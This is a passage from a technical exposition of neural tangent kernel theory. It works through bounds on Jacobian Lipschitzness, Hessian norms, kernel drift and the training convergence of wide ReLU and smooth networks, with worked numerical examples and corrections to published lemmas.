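Here W is any set of weights near initialization and W′ is the step. The last term is the ordinary smoothness error. The term before it accounts for neurons that switch and is proportional to the length of the step instead of its square. It also contains a factor of √F, so it vanishes as the loss approaches zero and does not prevent gradient descent from reaching zero loss. As m grows, this term shrinks relative to the last one.

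The number of neurons that switch depends on the distance ω that the weights have moved, which Allen-Zhu and colleagues measure by the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the change in a weight matrix can stretch a vector. In the standard parameterization, a layer's pre-activations have typical size 1/√m. About sm neurons have pre-activations within s/√m of zero, and all of these might switch. Any other neuron switches only if its pre-activation changes by at least s/√m. Since the vector of changes has length of order ω, at most about $\omega^2m/s^2$ neurons can change by that much. The two counts are equal when $s = \omega^{2/3}$, which gives a total of order $m\omega^{2/3}$. The full bound for a deep network has an additional factor of L.

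Gradient descent moves the weights by a distance of order $1/\sqrt m$, times a factor that depends on the data, because the gradient has length of order $\sqrt m$, the learning rate is of order $1/m$, and the loss shrinks exponentially, which keeps the sum of the steps finite. At this distance, the bound allows about $m^{2/3}$ switches per layer on each input, so again the number can grow while the fraction, $m^{-1/3}$, shrinks. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also show that the relative change in the tangent kernel is at most of order $\omega^{1/3}L^3$ up to logarithms, where $\omega$ is the distance moved and $L$ is the depth. For a fixed depth, this is $m^{-1/6}$, which shrinks much more slowly than the $1/\sqrt m$ for two layers. The bound covers the worst possible movement of that size, and gradient descent may well change the kernel less.

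The required widths are also far larger. Polaczyk and Cyranka list the requirement of Allen-Zhu and colleagues as $N^{24}L^{12}$, which for 1,000 examples is 10⁷² before the factor for depth. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) reduced the dependence on N to N⁸. Nguyen's result needs only one wide layer, whose width can be as small as N under suitable initial conditions, and the other layers can have any constant width. Allen-Zhu and colleagues did not try to optimize their polynomial, and they note that practical training often takes the weights outside the region their theorem covers.

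Zou, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, independently proved a similar theorem for binary classification, with a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. They too show that the weights stay in a small region around their initial values, where the loss is well enough behaved for gradient descent to make progress. Their assumption about the data is milder, since only inputs with different labels must be at least a distance φ apart.

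Allen-Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the polynomial factors in the width they require to their worst-case treatment of the ReLU's kink. They expect much better bounds for smooth activation functions, whose gradients change gradually as the weights move.

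## A deep smooth network at initialization: how quickly its gradients can change

The slope of a smooth activation function changes gradually, so a neuron whose pre-activation moves a little keeps nearly the same derivative, and there are no switches to count. The slope of tanh, for example, also never exceeds 1. To bound the kernel drift in a deep network of such neurons, it is enough to bound how much the Jacobian can change when the weights move a given distance. Lee and colleagues did this in a lemma on the local Lipschitzness of the Jacobian, and their training bounds for deep networks depend on it.

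The lemma covers fully connected networks with L hidden layers of width m. Starting from the input $\alpha^0 = x$, each layer computes

$$z^l = W^l\alpha^{l-1} + b^l, \qquad \alpha^l = \varphi(z^l),$$

and the output is $f = v\cdot\alpha^L$ plus a bias. The vector $z^l$ holds the layer's pre-activations and $\alpha^l$ its outputs. The activation function φ must have a bounded slope, and the slope must change by at most some constant β per unit of pre-activation. For tanh, β is about 0.77. ReLU fails the second requirement because its slope jumps.

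### The lemma in the standard parameterization

There is a constant κ such that for every C, with high probability, all weight vectors $w$ and $w'$ within a distance $C/\sqrt m$ of the initial weights satisfy

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\|J(w)\|_F \le \kappa, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\|J(w)-J(w')\|_F \le \kappa\,\|w-w'\|.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ of a matrix is the Euclidean length of the vector of its entries. The first inequality limits how fast the outputs can change as the weights move, and the second limits how fast the Jacobian can change. So everywhere in the ball, the Jacobian divided by $\sqrt m$ is within $\kappa C/\sqrt m$ of its initial value.

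κ must not depend on C, because C is chosen later, in the training proof, based on κ. Only the minimum width required by the lemma may depend on C. As in the ReLU proof, the inequalities hold simultaneously for all weights in the ball, so they apply to the trained weights.

### Forward, backward and the product

The derivative of the output with respect to a single weight is a product of two numbers:

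$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial W^l_{ij}} = \delta^l_i\,\alpha^{l-1}_j, \qquad \delta^l_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial z^l_i}.$$

The factor $\alpha^{l-1}_j$ is the signal coming into the weight, and $\delta^l_i$ is the sensitivity of the output to the neuron that the weight feeds. The gradient for one weight matrix has Euclidean length $\|\delta^l\|\,\|\alpha^{l-1}\|$. The proof bounds the lengths of both vectors and then how much each vector can change.

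Both vectors come from repeated multiplication by weight matrices, so the first step is to bound how much each matrix can stretch a vector. An m × m matrix of independent standard normal numbers stretches no vector by more than a factor of $2\sqrt m + t$, except with probability at most $2e^{-t^2/2}$. In the standard parameterization, with variance exactly 1/m, the weights are √m times smaller, so setting $t = \sqrt m$ gives a factor of at most 3, with a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻²² at m = 100. This factor is far smaller than the length of the matrix's m² entries taken together as one vector, which is about √m. Moving the weights by $C/\sqrt m$ changes the factor by at most $C/\sqrt m$, which is negligible in a wide network. The first weight matrix has one column per input entry, and it turns an input of fixed length into a vector of length of order √m.

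Going forward, each layer multiplies the length of the signal by at most 3 times the largest slope of φ, apart from the contributions of the biases and φ(0). Every $\alpha^l$ therefore has length at most of order √m, as one would expect of m numbers of ordinary size. To see how fast the signal can change, compare two sets of weights a distance Δ apart:

$$z - z' = (W-W')\,\alpha + W'(\alpha-\alpha') + (b-b').$$

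The first term has length at most $\Delta\|\alpha\|$, which is of order $\sqrt m\,\Delta$. The second is at most 3 times the change in the previous layer's output, and the third is at most $\Delta$. Applying these bounds layer by layer shows that every pre-activation vector changes by at most order $\sqrt m\,\Delta$. When $\Delta$ is of order $1/\sqrt m$, each layer's change has length of order 1, or typically about $1/\sqrt m$ per neuron.

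The backward pass starts from the output weights. Write $g^l$ for the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to $\alpha^l$. Then $g^L = v$, and

$$\delta^l_i = \varphi'(z^l_i)\,g^l_i, \qquad g^{l-1} = (W^l)^\top\delta^l .$$

The vector $v$ of output weights has m entries of variance 1/m, so its length is about 1. Backpropagating through each earlier layer multiplies the length by at most a constant, so $\delta^l$ stays bounded at every width.

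The change in $\delta^l$ has two parts:

$$\delta_i - \delta'_i = \varphi'(z'_i)\,(g_i-g'_i) + \big(\varphi'(z_i)-\varphi'(z'_i)\big)\,g_i .$$

The layer above already provides a bound on the first part. The second part needs the smoothness of φ. Since the slope changes by at most β per unit of pre-activation, this part has length at most

$$\beta\,\max_i|g_i|\;\|z-z'\|.$$

The last factor is of order $\sqrt m\,\Delta$, and the largest entry of $g$ is about $1/\sqrt m$, up to a logarithm, so the factors of $\sqrt m$ cancel and leave a constant times $\Delta$. The bound has to use the largest entry of $g$ because the Euclidean length of $g$ is of order 1, which would make the bound larger by a factor of about $\sqrt m$. With a ReLU, the slope can change by 1 however little the pre-activation moves, so no finite $\beta$ exists.

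For a weight matrix, the final step is

$$\delta\alpha^\top - \delta'\alpha'^\top = (\delta-\delta')\,\alpha^\top + \delta'(\alpha-\alpha')^\top .$$

The first term multiplies a change of order Δ by a signal of length √m, and the second multiplies a sensitivity of order 1 by a change of order $\sqrt m\,\Delta$. Both terms are therefore of order $\sqrt m\,\Delta$, and dividing by √m gives the second inequality of the lemma.

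Lee and colleagues describe the forward and backward estimates as "not difficult to show" and give only a hint of the induction. Carrying out the induction produces a logarithm that their statement lacks. The output weights are normal random numbers of typical size $1/\sqrt m$, but the largest is about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ times bigger. In a network with at least two hidden layers, moving only the weights that feed the neuron with this largest output weight can change the normalized Jacobian at a rate of order $\sqrt{\log m}$. So κ in the second inequality has to grow with width, though very slowly. The largest of 10,000 standard normal numbers is typically about 4 in absolute value, and the largest of a million is about 5.

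### How depth and data enter the constant

The constant depends much more strongly on depth. Each layer can multiply the estimates by up to 3 times the largest slope, so the bound on κ grows exponentially with L. For ten layers of tanh neurons, the backward estimate contains a factor of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000.

This bound is pessimistic for the network at initialization. A random weight matrix multiplies the length of a vector chosen independently of it by about 1, and the slopes of tanh then shorten the vector. The proof uses a factor of 3 because the difference between two points in the ball may lie in the direction that a matrix stretches most.

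The constant κ depends on the training data mainly through the number of examples. The squared Frobenius norm adds up the squared gradient lengths for all N examples, so if a constant κ′ works for each input separately, $\kappa = \sqrt N\,\kappa'$ works for the whole Jacobian. For 1,000 examples, this multiplies the constant by about 32. The inputs must also have bounded length, but they can be arbitrarily close to one another because κ does not depend on the angles between them. By contrast, two similar inputs can bring the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel close to zero.

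### The factor missing from the NTK version

Since an NTK weight is √m times the corresponding standard weight, the ball of radius $C/\sqrt m$ becomes a ball of radius C, which does not shrink with width, and the Jacobian becomes √m times smaller. Substituting both into the lemma gives

$$\|J_{\text{NTK}}(\omega)-J_{\text{NTK}}(\omega')\|_F = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\|J(w)-J(w')\|_F \le \kappa\,\|w-w'\| = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt m}\,\|\omega-\omega'\| .$$

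So the Lipschitz constant in the NTK parameterization must shrink like $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithmic factors. The table compares the two parameterizations for a single input, omitting constant and logarithmic factors.

| | Standard | NTK |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the ball | 1/√m | 1 |
| Length of the gradient | √m | 1 |
| Largest change in the gradient per unit distance | √m | 1/√m |
| Largest change in the gradient across the ball | 1 | 1/√m |
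| The same change relative to the gradient's length | 1/√m | 1/√m |

In the appendix of Lee and colleagues' paper, the NTK version of the lemma gives the ball a fixed radius C but leaves the Lipschitz constant at κ, without the factor of $1/\sqrt m$. That statement is true for wide networks, since a smaller constant would also work, but it is too weak for its purpose because it limits the kernel drift only to about $2\kappa^2C$ at every width. The first part of the lemma already implies that the kernel has norm at most κ², so any two kernels in the ball differ by at most 2κ². For any C of at least 1, the printed Lipschitz bound therefore adds no further limit on the drift. The drift of order $1/\sqrt m$ in the accompanying theorem requires the missing factor.

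*A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* gives a corrected statement. For every input of length at most 1 and all NTK weight vectors within a distance C of initialization, with high probability,

$$\|\nabla f(\omega;x)\| \le \kappa', \qquad \|\nabla f(\omega;x)-\nabla f(\omega';x)\| \le \kappa'\,\frac{(\log m)^c}{\sqrt m}\,\|\omega-\omega'\| .$$

The exponent c depends only on the architecture. The paper notes that other work sometimes omits the logarithm.

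The conversion above explains the factor but does not fully prove this statement, because it does not apply to first-layer weights and biases. These parameters can move only a distance of order $1/\sqrt m$ in a standard ball of radius $C/\sqrt m$, but they can move a distance of $C$ in the NTK ball. The larger ball requires a separate proof.

*A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization* credits the standard version to Lee and colleagues and the more formal NTK version to Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) also credits Liu and colleagues with the NTK version, for fully connected networks, residual networks and convolutional networks with many channels. Their network has no biases, but the same estimates cover biases because a bias adds directly to a pre-activation.

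### The Hessian of one hidden layer

Liu and colleagues work with the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the network's output for one input with respect to all the weights. This differs from the Hessian of the loss, which also depends on the residual. The spectral norm of H is the fastest rate at which the output's gradient can change as the weights move. For a twice-differentiable network, a bound on this norm throughout a ball is therefore equivalent to a Lipschitz bound on the gradient there.

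Their simplest case is a network with one hidden layer and a single number x as input:

$$f(w) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m v_i\,\varphi(w_ix).$$

The $w_i$ start as standard normal numbers, and each $v_i$ is +1 or −1 and stays fixed. Differentiating once gives m numbers of size about $1/\sqrt m$, and the squared length of the gradient is

$$\|\nabla f\|^2 = \frac{x^2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\varphi'(w_ix)^2 .$$

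This is an average over the neurons, so it settles at a fixed value as m grows. Differentiating again gives

$$H_{ii} = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,v_i\,\varphi''(w_ix)\,x^2, \qquad H_{ij} = 0 \;\text{ for } i\ne j .$$

The off-diagonal entries are zero because each term in the sum contains only one trainable weight.

The entries of the gradient and the diagonal entries of the Hessian are both of order $1/\sqrt m$. In the gradient, m such entries combine into a vector of length of order 1. In the Hessian, each acts on its own coordinate, and a diagonal matrix stretches no vector by more than its largest entry. So

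$$\|H\| = \max_i|H_{ii}| \le \frac{\beta x^2}{\sqrt m}.$$

With tanh neurons and x = 1, the gradient has length about 0.68 at any large width, while the Hessian's norm is at most $0.77/\sqrt m$. For this network, the Hessian bound holds for all values of the trainable weights.

*The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* repeats the calculation with normally distributed output weights. The largest entry then includes the largest output weight, and the norm becomes of order $\sqrt{\log m}/\sqrt m$. The same logarithm appears in the backward estimate.

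Liu and colleagues use the Hessian to dispute the common explanation that the kernel stays nearly constant because the weights hardly move. In the NTK parameterization, as in the ±1 example, each weight moves by only about $1/\sqrt m$, but the displacement of the whole weight vector does not shrink as $m$ grows. The error of the linearized model depends on this displacement and the Hessian's spectral norm, so the small movement of individual weights cannot explain why the error is small.

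Their objection is right for the NTK parameterization but not for the standard one, where the displacement shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ and the Hessian's norm grows like $\sqrt m$. Liu and colleagues point out that changing the parameterization multiplies the kernel and the Hessian by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged. The relative change in the gradient is roughly the Hessian's norm times the displacement, divided by the gradient's length, and it falls like $1/\sqrt m$ in both parameterizations. Whether one attributes this to small movement or low curvature depends on the parameterization.

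### Why depth does not spoil the scaling

In a deep network the Hessian is no longer diagonal. A weight in an early layer affects every neuron in the layers above it, so weights in different layers have nonzero mixed derivatives. Liu and colleagues show that the Hessian's norm still falls like $1/\sqrt m$, because the second derivative of each layer's activation function still applies to each neuron separately.

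Choose two directions of length 1 in the space of NTK weights. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the rates at which the pre-activation of neuron i in some layer changes as the weights move in the first and second direction. The vectors p and q have bounded length, whatever the width. Through this layer, moving in the first direction changes the output at the rate

$$\sum_i g_i\,\varphi'(z_i)\,p_i ,$$

where $g_i$ is again the derivative of the output with respect to the neuron's activation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the largest slope times $\|g\|\,\|p\|$. The curvature of the activation function contributes to the second derivative the sum

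$$\sum_i g_i\,\varphi''(z_i)\,p_i\,q_i \;\le\; \beta\,\max_i|g_i|\;\|p\|\,\|q\| .$$

The Euclidean length of $g$ therefore controls the gradient, while its largest entry controls the curvature. If the $m$ entries of $g$ have similar sizes and a combined length of 1, the largest is only about $1/\sqrt m$. If one neuron had most of the influence on the output, the largest entry would be nearly as large as the length of $g$.

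The Hessian has another contribution because pre-activations contain products of weights and the previous layer's outputs. These products have a nonzero mixed second derivative even if φ is linear. In the NTK parameterization, each product carries a factor of $1/\sqrt m$, so this contribution is also of order $1/\sqrt m$. Liu and colleagues omit this term from their printed formula for the mixed derivative of a hidden layer, though they include the corresponding term for the output weights. Adding the missing term does not change the order of their bound.

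It remains to show that no entry of $g$ is unusually large. In the last hidden layer, $g$ consists of the NTK output weights divided by $\sqrt m$, so its largest entry is of order $\sqrt{\log m}/\sqrt m$. In an earlier layer, each entry is a sum of $m$ random weights multiplied by the sensitivities of the layer above, divided by $\sqrt m$. The terms have random signs and largely cancel, so each entry is again roughly of order $1/\sqrt m$. Liu and colleagues prove this for all entries of a layer at once, up to logarithmic factors, with a failure probability of at most $m\,e^{-c(\ln m)^2}$ for some positive constant $c$. This bound falls faster than any power of $1/m$, so the result can cover many training inputs at once.

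The bound must also hold away from the initial weights. A change in the weights of length R could fall entirely on one output weight, raising it from about 1 to about R. Because of the factor of $1/\sqrt m$, the corresponding entry of $g$ would still change by only $R/\sqrt m$. Working backward from the output, Liu and colleagues show that the change in the whole vector $g$ has Euclidean length of order $1/\sqrt m$, up to logarithms, in every hidden layer, so no single entry can change by more than that. As before, they use the smoothness of φ to limit the change in the slopes.

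Together these estimates show that for any fixed radius R, with high probability,

$$\|H(w)\| \le \frac{\text{constant}\times(\log m)^c}{\sqrt m} \qquad\text{whenever } \|w-w_0\|\le R .$$

The constant again grows exponentially with depth. Liu and colleagues' general inequality multiplies the largest entry of $g$ by a norm of the layers' second derivatives and by

$$L\,(L^2\Lambda^{2L} + L\Lambda^L + 1),$$

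where Λ limits how much one layer can amplify a change in its input. With three hidden layers and Λ = 3, this factor is already 19,929. If everything else in the bound were exactly $1/\sqrt m$, it would fall below 1 only at a width of about 400 million. The result therefore explains the trend with width but gives no useful estimate of how wide a practical network must be.

The same scaling holds for convolutional and residual networks. In a convolutional network, the width is the number of channels, and each convolutional layer is fully connected across channels. A residual network adds each layer's input to its output, which adds an identity matrix to the layer's first derivatives and leaves its second derivatives unchanged. The scaling also holds when hidden layers have different widths, with m as the smallest width. But the output layer must be linear, and keeping even one hidden layer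 narrow can prevent the Hessian from shrinking at all.

### From a small Hessian to a small kernel drift

Suppose that for every training input, the Hessian's norm is at most ε throughout the ball of radius R. The gradient for one input changes by

$$\nabla f(w)-\nabla f(w_0) = \int_0^1 H\big(w_0+t(w-w_0)\big)\,(w-w_0)\,dt .$$

The straight path from $w_0$ to $w$ stays inside the ball, so the change has length at most εR. Writing $\nabla f_i$ for the gradient on input i, with a superscript 0 for its initial value, the change in an entry of the tangent kernel is

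$$K_{ik}-K^0_{ik} = (\nabla f_i-\nabla f_i^0)\cdot\nabla f_k + \nabla f_i^0\cdot(\nabla f_k-\nabla f_k^0).$$

If every gradient in the ball has length at most κ′, each entry of the kernel changes by at most $2\kappa'\varepsilon R$. The kernel has N² entries, so the Frobenius norm of its drift is at most $2N\kappa'\varepsilon R$. Since ε is of order $1/\sqrt m$ up to logarithms, this bound shrinks at the same rate for fixed R. For deep ReLU networks, Allen-Zhu and colleagues' bound on the relative drift shrinks only like $m^{-1/6}$. At a width of a million, $1/\sqrt m$ is 0.001 and $m^{-1/6}$ is 0.1, before constants and logarithms.

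For the one-hidden-layer tanh network with x = 1, we can calculate all the constants. The table gives the bound for a displacement of length 1.

| Width m | Length of initial gradient | Bound on Hessian norm | Bound on relative kernel drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.077 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.0077 | 2.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.68 | 0.00077 | 0.23% |

Liu and colleagues also prove an exact counterpart, that the tangent kernel is constant over the whole space of weights if and only if the network is linear in its weights. A linear network has a constant gradient, so its kernel is constant. Conversely, if the kernel is constant, then for each input the gradient has the same length c at all weights. Along a path that follows the gradient uphill from any starting point, the output rises by c per unit of distance, which is the fastest rise possible in any direction. If the path curved,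 a straight line between its endpoints would produce the same rise over a shorter distance, which is impossible. So every such path is straight, and the rest of the proof shows that the surfaces of equal output are parallel planes.

The equivalence between a constant kernel and a linear model can fail inside a ball. For example, the function $f(w)=\|w\|$ is not linear, but its gradient has length 1 everywhere except at the origin, so its kernel is constant in any ball that excludes the origin. It is therefore safer to show that the Hessian is small, since a small Hessian limits both the kernel drift and the error of the linearized model.

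The drift bound covers movement in any direction, and in the worst direction the drift can come close to it. In the tanh network at m = 10,000, moving every hidden weight by 0.01 towards zero, where tanh is steepest, gives a displacement of length 1 and raises the kernel by about 1.3%, compared with the bound of 2.3%. But gradient descent changes $w_i$ in proportion to $v_i\varphi'(w_ix)$, and because the signs $v_i$ are random, about as many neurons become steeper as become flatter. Their first-order effects on the kernel largely cancel, so the drift is of order $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$.

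## A deep smooth network in training: bounds on loss, movement and kernel drift

The Lipschitz lemma limits how much the Jacobian can change inside a small ball around the initial weights, but it does not show that gradient descent stays in that ball. Lee and colleagues proved that it does if the network is wide enough. Their theorem bounds the residual, the distance the weights travel and the kernel drift at every step of training.

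### The theorem

The network is fully connected and uses the standard parameterization. Gradient descent trains all the weights on the squared loss, with every step using all N examples and a learning rate of $\eta_0/m$. The tangent kernel is $K_t = J_tJ_t^\top/m$. The theorem has five assumptions:

- All hidden layers have the same width m. (The proof also works for widths that grow in fixed proportion to one another.)
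- As m grows, the kernel at initialization converges to a matrix $K^\infty$ whose smallest eigenvalue λ is positive.
- The training inputs are bounded and distinct.
- The activation function has a bounded slope, and the slope changes at a bounded rate, as in the lemma.
- The constant $\eta_0$ is below $2/(\lambda+\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $K^\infty$.

The second assumption implies that the inputs are distinct. Two equal inputs would have equal gradients, which would give the kernel two equal rows and make λ zero.

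The last assumption concerns the linearized model, where each step multiplies an error pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ by $1-\eta_0\lambda_i$. If $\eta_0$ is below $2/(\lambda+\lambda_{\max})$, the pattern with the smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda$, shrinks slowest, so each step multiplies the size of every pattern by at most $1-\eta_0\lambda$. If $\eta_0$ is between this limit and $2/\lambda_{\max}$, the linearized model still converges, but the pattern with the largest eigenvalue shrinks slowest. The two limits are nearly equal when $\lambda$ is much smaller than $\lambda_{\max}$, as it usually is.

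The bounds use the constant κ from the lemma, which limits both the size of $J/\sqrt m$ and how fast it changes. They also use a constant $R_0$ that exceeds the length of the initial residual with high probability. The same $R_0$ works at all large widths because the initial outputs approach normal random variables whose variance does not depend on m.

For any chosen failure probability δ, there is a minimum width above which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following bounds hold for every t:

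$$\|r_t\| \le \Big(1-\frac{\eta_0\lambda}{3}\Big)^t R_0,$$

$$\sum_{j=1}^{t}\|w_j-w_{j-1}\| \le \frac{3\kappa R_0}{\lambda\sqrt m},$$

$$\|K_t-K_0\|_F \le \frac{6\kappa^3R_0}{\lambda\sqrt m}.$$

The second bound covers the length of the whole path, which is at least as large as the displacement.

### How each bound supports the next

The proof is by induction over training steps. Set $C = 3\kappa R_0/\lambda$ and apply the lemma to the ball of radius $C/\sqrt m$. Suppose the first two bounds hold up to step $t$, so the weights are still in the ball.

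The next step is $w_{t+1}-w_t = -(\eta_0/m)\,J_t^\top r_t$. Inside the ball $J_t$ stretches no vector by more than $\kappa\sqrt m$, so

$$\|w_{t+1}-w_t\| \le \frac{\eta_0}{m}\,\kappa\sqrt m\,\|r_t\| \le \frac{\eta_0\kappa R_0}{\sqrt m}\Big(1-\frac{\eta_0\lambda}{3}\Big)^t .$$

The step lengths are therefore at most the terms of a geometric series, whose sum is $3/(\eta_0\lambda)$ times its first term. The learning rate cancels, because a smaller rate means shorter steps but more of them. The sum is $3\kappa R_0/(\lambda\sqrt m)$, so the path-length bound holds at step t + 1 and the new weights are also in the ball.

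It remains to show that the residual shrinks. The outputs change by $\bar J\,(w_{t+1}-w_t)$, where $\bar J$ is the average of the Jacobian along the straight line from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$. Lee and colleagues use the Jacobian at a single point of this line, but the mean value theorem provides such a point only for one output at a time. The average repairs the argument, since the whole line lies in the ball and the lemma's bounds apply to it. The new residual is

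$$r_{t+1} = \Big(I-\frac{\eta_0}{m}\bar J J_t^\top\Big)\,r_t .$$

If $\bar JJ_t^\top/m$ were exactly $K^\infty$, the residual would shrink by a factor of at least $1-\eta_0\lambda$. The matrix differs from $K^\infty$ for two reasons. First, the kernel at initialization is random, but in a wide enough network it is within λ/3 of its limit. Second, the weights have moved. By the lemma,

$$\frac1m\|\bar JJ_t^\top-J_0J_0^\top\| \le 2\kappa^2\cdot\frac{3\kappa R_0}{\lambda\sqrt m} = \frac{6\kappa^3R_0}{\lambda\sqrt m}.$$

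This is at most λ/3 exactly when

$$m \ge \Big(\frac{18\kappa^3R_0}{\lambda^2}\Big)^2 .$$

Under this condition the two differences together add at most $2\eta_0\lambda/3$ to the contraction factor, so the factor is at most $1-\eta_0\lambda/3$, which completes the induction. The drift bound follows from the same calculation with $J_t$ in place of $\bar J$.

The logarithm in the lemma's second inequality also appears in the width condition and the drift bound. The path-length bound uses only the first inequality, so it does not change.

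### A worked example

If κ = 2, $R_0$ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the condition becomes √m ≥ 576, so the width m must be at least 331,776. At that width, the path length is at most 12/576, or about 0.021, and the kernel drift is at most 96/576, which is λ/3.

If the network has two hidden layers, the matrix between them contains about 110 billion weights and has an initial length of about 576, so the whole path is less than 0.004% of that length.

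Suppose also that $\lambda_{\max}$ is 1.5, which allows $\eta_0$ = 0.9. The theorem guarantees that each step multiplies the residual by at most 0.85, so 43 steps are enough to reduce it by a factor of 1,000. In the linearized model with kernel $K^\infty$, each step multiplies the slowest-shrinking pattern by 0.55, so 12 steps are enough for the same reduction.

A drift of λ/3 is small enough for convergence but too large to call the training lazy. The bound falls below 1% of λ only when the width reaches about 369 million. The threshold is proportional to $\kappa^6R_0^2/\lambda^4$, so doubling κ multiplies it by 64 and halving λ multiplies it by 16.

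A width of 331,776 may still be too small, because the network must also be wide enough for the lemma to hold, for the initial residual to stay below $R_0$ and for the initial kernel to be close to its limit. Lee and colleagues give no formulas for the widths these three conditions require.

### Gradient flow and a smaller threshold

For gradient flow, Lee and colleagues prove the same path and drift bounds, with $e^{-\eta_0\lambda t/3}$ in place of the powers of $1-\eta_0\lambda/3$. The proof is by contradiction, like the one for the two-layer ReLU network, and uses λ/3 as the lower bound on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue inside the ball.

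The width condition can be much weaker for gradient flow, because the proof above is wasteful in two places. One is the speed of the weights, which it bounds by the largest possible stretch of the Jacobian. It is better to compare the speed with how fast the residual falls. While the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is at least λ/3, the vector $J^\top r$ has length at least $\sqrt{m\lambda/3}\,\|r\|$, and so

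$$-\frac{d}{dt}\|r\| = \frac{\eta_0}{m}\frac{\|J^\top r\|^2}{\|r\|} \ge \sqrt{\frac{m\lambda}{3}}\;\Big\|\frac{dw}{dt}\Big\| .$$

Every unit of distance travelled reduces the residual by at least $\sqrt{m\lambda/3}$. The residual starts below $R_0$ and cannot become negative in length, so the path length is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt3\,R_0}{\sqrt{\lambda m}} .$$

This is only √3 times the bound for a linearized model with smallest eigenvalue λ, and κ has disappeared.

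The other wasteful step bounds the change in the whole kernel, although convergence needs only its smallest eigenvalue. The square root of that eigenvalue is the smallest singular value of $J/\sqrt m$, and by the lemma it changes by at most κ per unit of distance. It starts at $\sqrt{2\lambda/3}$ or more and has to stay above $\sqrt{\lambda/3}$, which leaves room for a change of about $0.239\sqrt\lambda$. With the shorter path, this is guaranteed if

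$$m \ge \Big(\frac{7.25\,\kappa R_0}{\lambda}\Big)^2 .$$

In the example, the threshold falls from 331,776 to 841, although the three unspecified widths still apply. Most of the original threshold therefore came from the method of proof. At a width of 841, the bound on the kernel drift is about 0.68, which is larger than λ, so the network is guaranteed to fit the data but its kernel may change a great deal. This bound guarantees a drift below 1% of λ only when the width is at least about 15 million.

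### How far the network strays from its linearized model

Small drift keeps the network's outputs close to those of the linearized model throughout training. Let $e$ be the difference between the two residuals under gradient flow, when both models start from the same weights. Subtracting their equations gives

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -\eta_0K_0\,e \;-\; \eta_0\,(K_t-K_0)\,r .$$

The second term pushes the models apart, but it fades as the residual r goes to zero. The first term pulls them back together. Let D be the largest kernel drift during training. The smallest eigenvalue of $K_0$ is at least 2λ/3, so

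$$\|e(t)\| \le \eta_0DR_0\int_0^t e^{-2\eta_0\lambda(t-s)/3}\,e^{-\eta_0\lambda s/3}\,ds \le \frac{3DR_0}{4\lambda} .$$

The theorem's drift bound implies that the gap is at most $4.5\,\kappa^3R_0^2/(\lambda^2\sqrt m)$. In the example, this bound is 144/√m, which is 0.25 at a width of 331,776 and 0.014 at a width of 100 million. Lee and colleagues obtain a bound of the same order, $R_0^2/\sqrt m$, from Grönwall's inequality, a standard way to bound a quantity whose growth depends on its own size.

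The gap closes again on the training inputs by the end of training, since both models fit the targets, but the two predictions can still differ on a new input. Small differences between the kernels accumulate while the residual is large, and the resulting gap remains. Lee and colleagues prove that this gap is also of order $1/\sqrt m$ for any single input of length at most 1.

### Which layers move

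In the NTK parameterization the learning rate is $\eta_0$ and the Jacobian is √m times smaller. The residual and drift bounds stay the same, but the path length is now at most

$$\frac{3\kappa R_0}{\lambda},$$

which does not shrink with width. In the example it is 12 for every sufficiently wide network. The main text of Lee and colleagues' paper gives this result in a form that is easy to misread: the displacement divided by √m is of order $1/\sqrt m$. That means only that the displacement itself stays bounded.

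Dividing this bound by a layer's initial length gives a bound on the layer's relative displacement. A matrix between two hidden layers has m² entries of typical size 1, so its initial length is about m and its relative displacement is at most of order 1/m. The input and output layers have only a constant times m weights, because the input and output dimensions do not grow with m. Their initial lengths are of order √m, so their relative displacements are at most of order 1/√m. Lee and colleagues give the same explanation for the rates they measured.

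The linearized model shows that the layers generally do move this far. The tangent kernel is a sum of contributions $K^{(l)}$ from the separate layers. Restricting the formula for the total displacement to layer l gives a squared length of

$$r_0^\top K_0^{-1}K^{(l)}K_0^{-1}r_0 .$$

These squared lengths add up to $r_0^\top K_0^{-1}r_0$. Since every $K^{(l)}$ approaches a fixed matrix as m grows, each layer's displacement also approaches a fixed value, which is zero only in special cases.

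In the standard parameterization with a single learning rate of $\eta_0/m$, the rates for the hidden and output weights are the same, but the input weights move much less. Their gradient has length of order 1 instead of $\sqrt{m}$, because they act directly on the input, whose length does not grow with $m$. The table omits constants.

| Weights | NTK: initial length | NTK: displacement | NTK: relative | Standard: initial length | Standard: displacement | Standard: relative |
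|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | √m | 1 | 1/√m | √m | 1/m | 1/m^1.5 |
| Between hidden layers | m | 1 | 1/m | √m | 1/√m | 1/m |
| Last hidden layer to output | √m | 1 | 1/√m | 1 | 1/√m | 1/√m |

In the NTK parameterization, a typical hidden weight moves by about $1/m$. The weight vector of a neuron with $m$ such incoming weights therefore moves by about $\sqrt m\times 1/m = 1/\sqrt m$, which agrees with Jacot and colleagues' result for the weights attached to one hidden neuron.

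### A lower bound on the displacement

A better proof could improve the constants in the movement bound but not its dependence on m. To fit an example, the output must change by the initial error. It cannot change by more than the distance moved times the largest gradient on the way. Liu and colleagues use this to show that the displacement is at least the initial error divided by the largest gradient norm:

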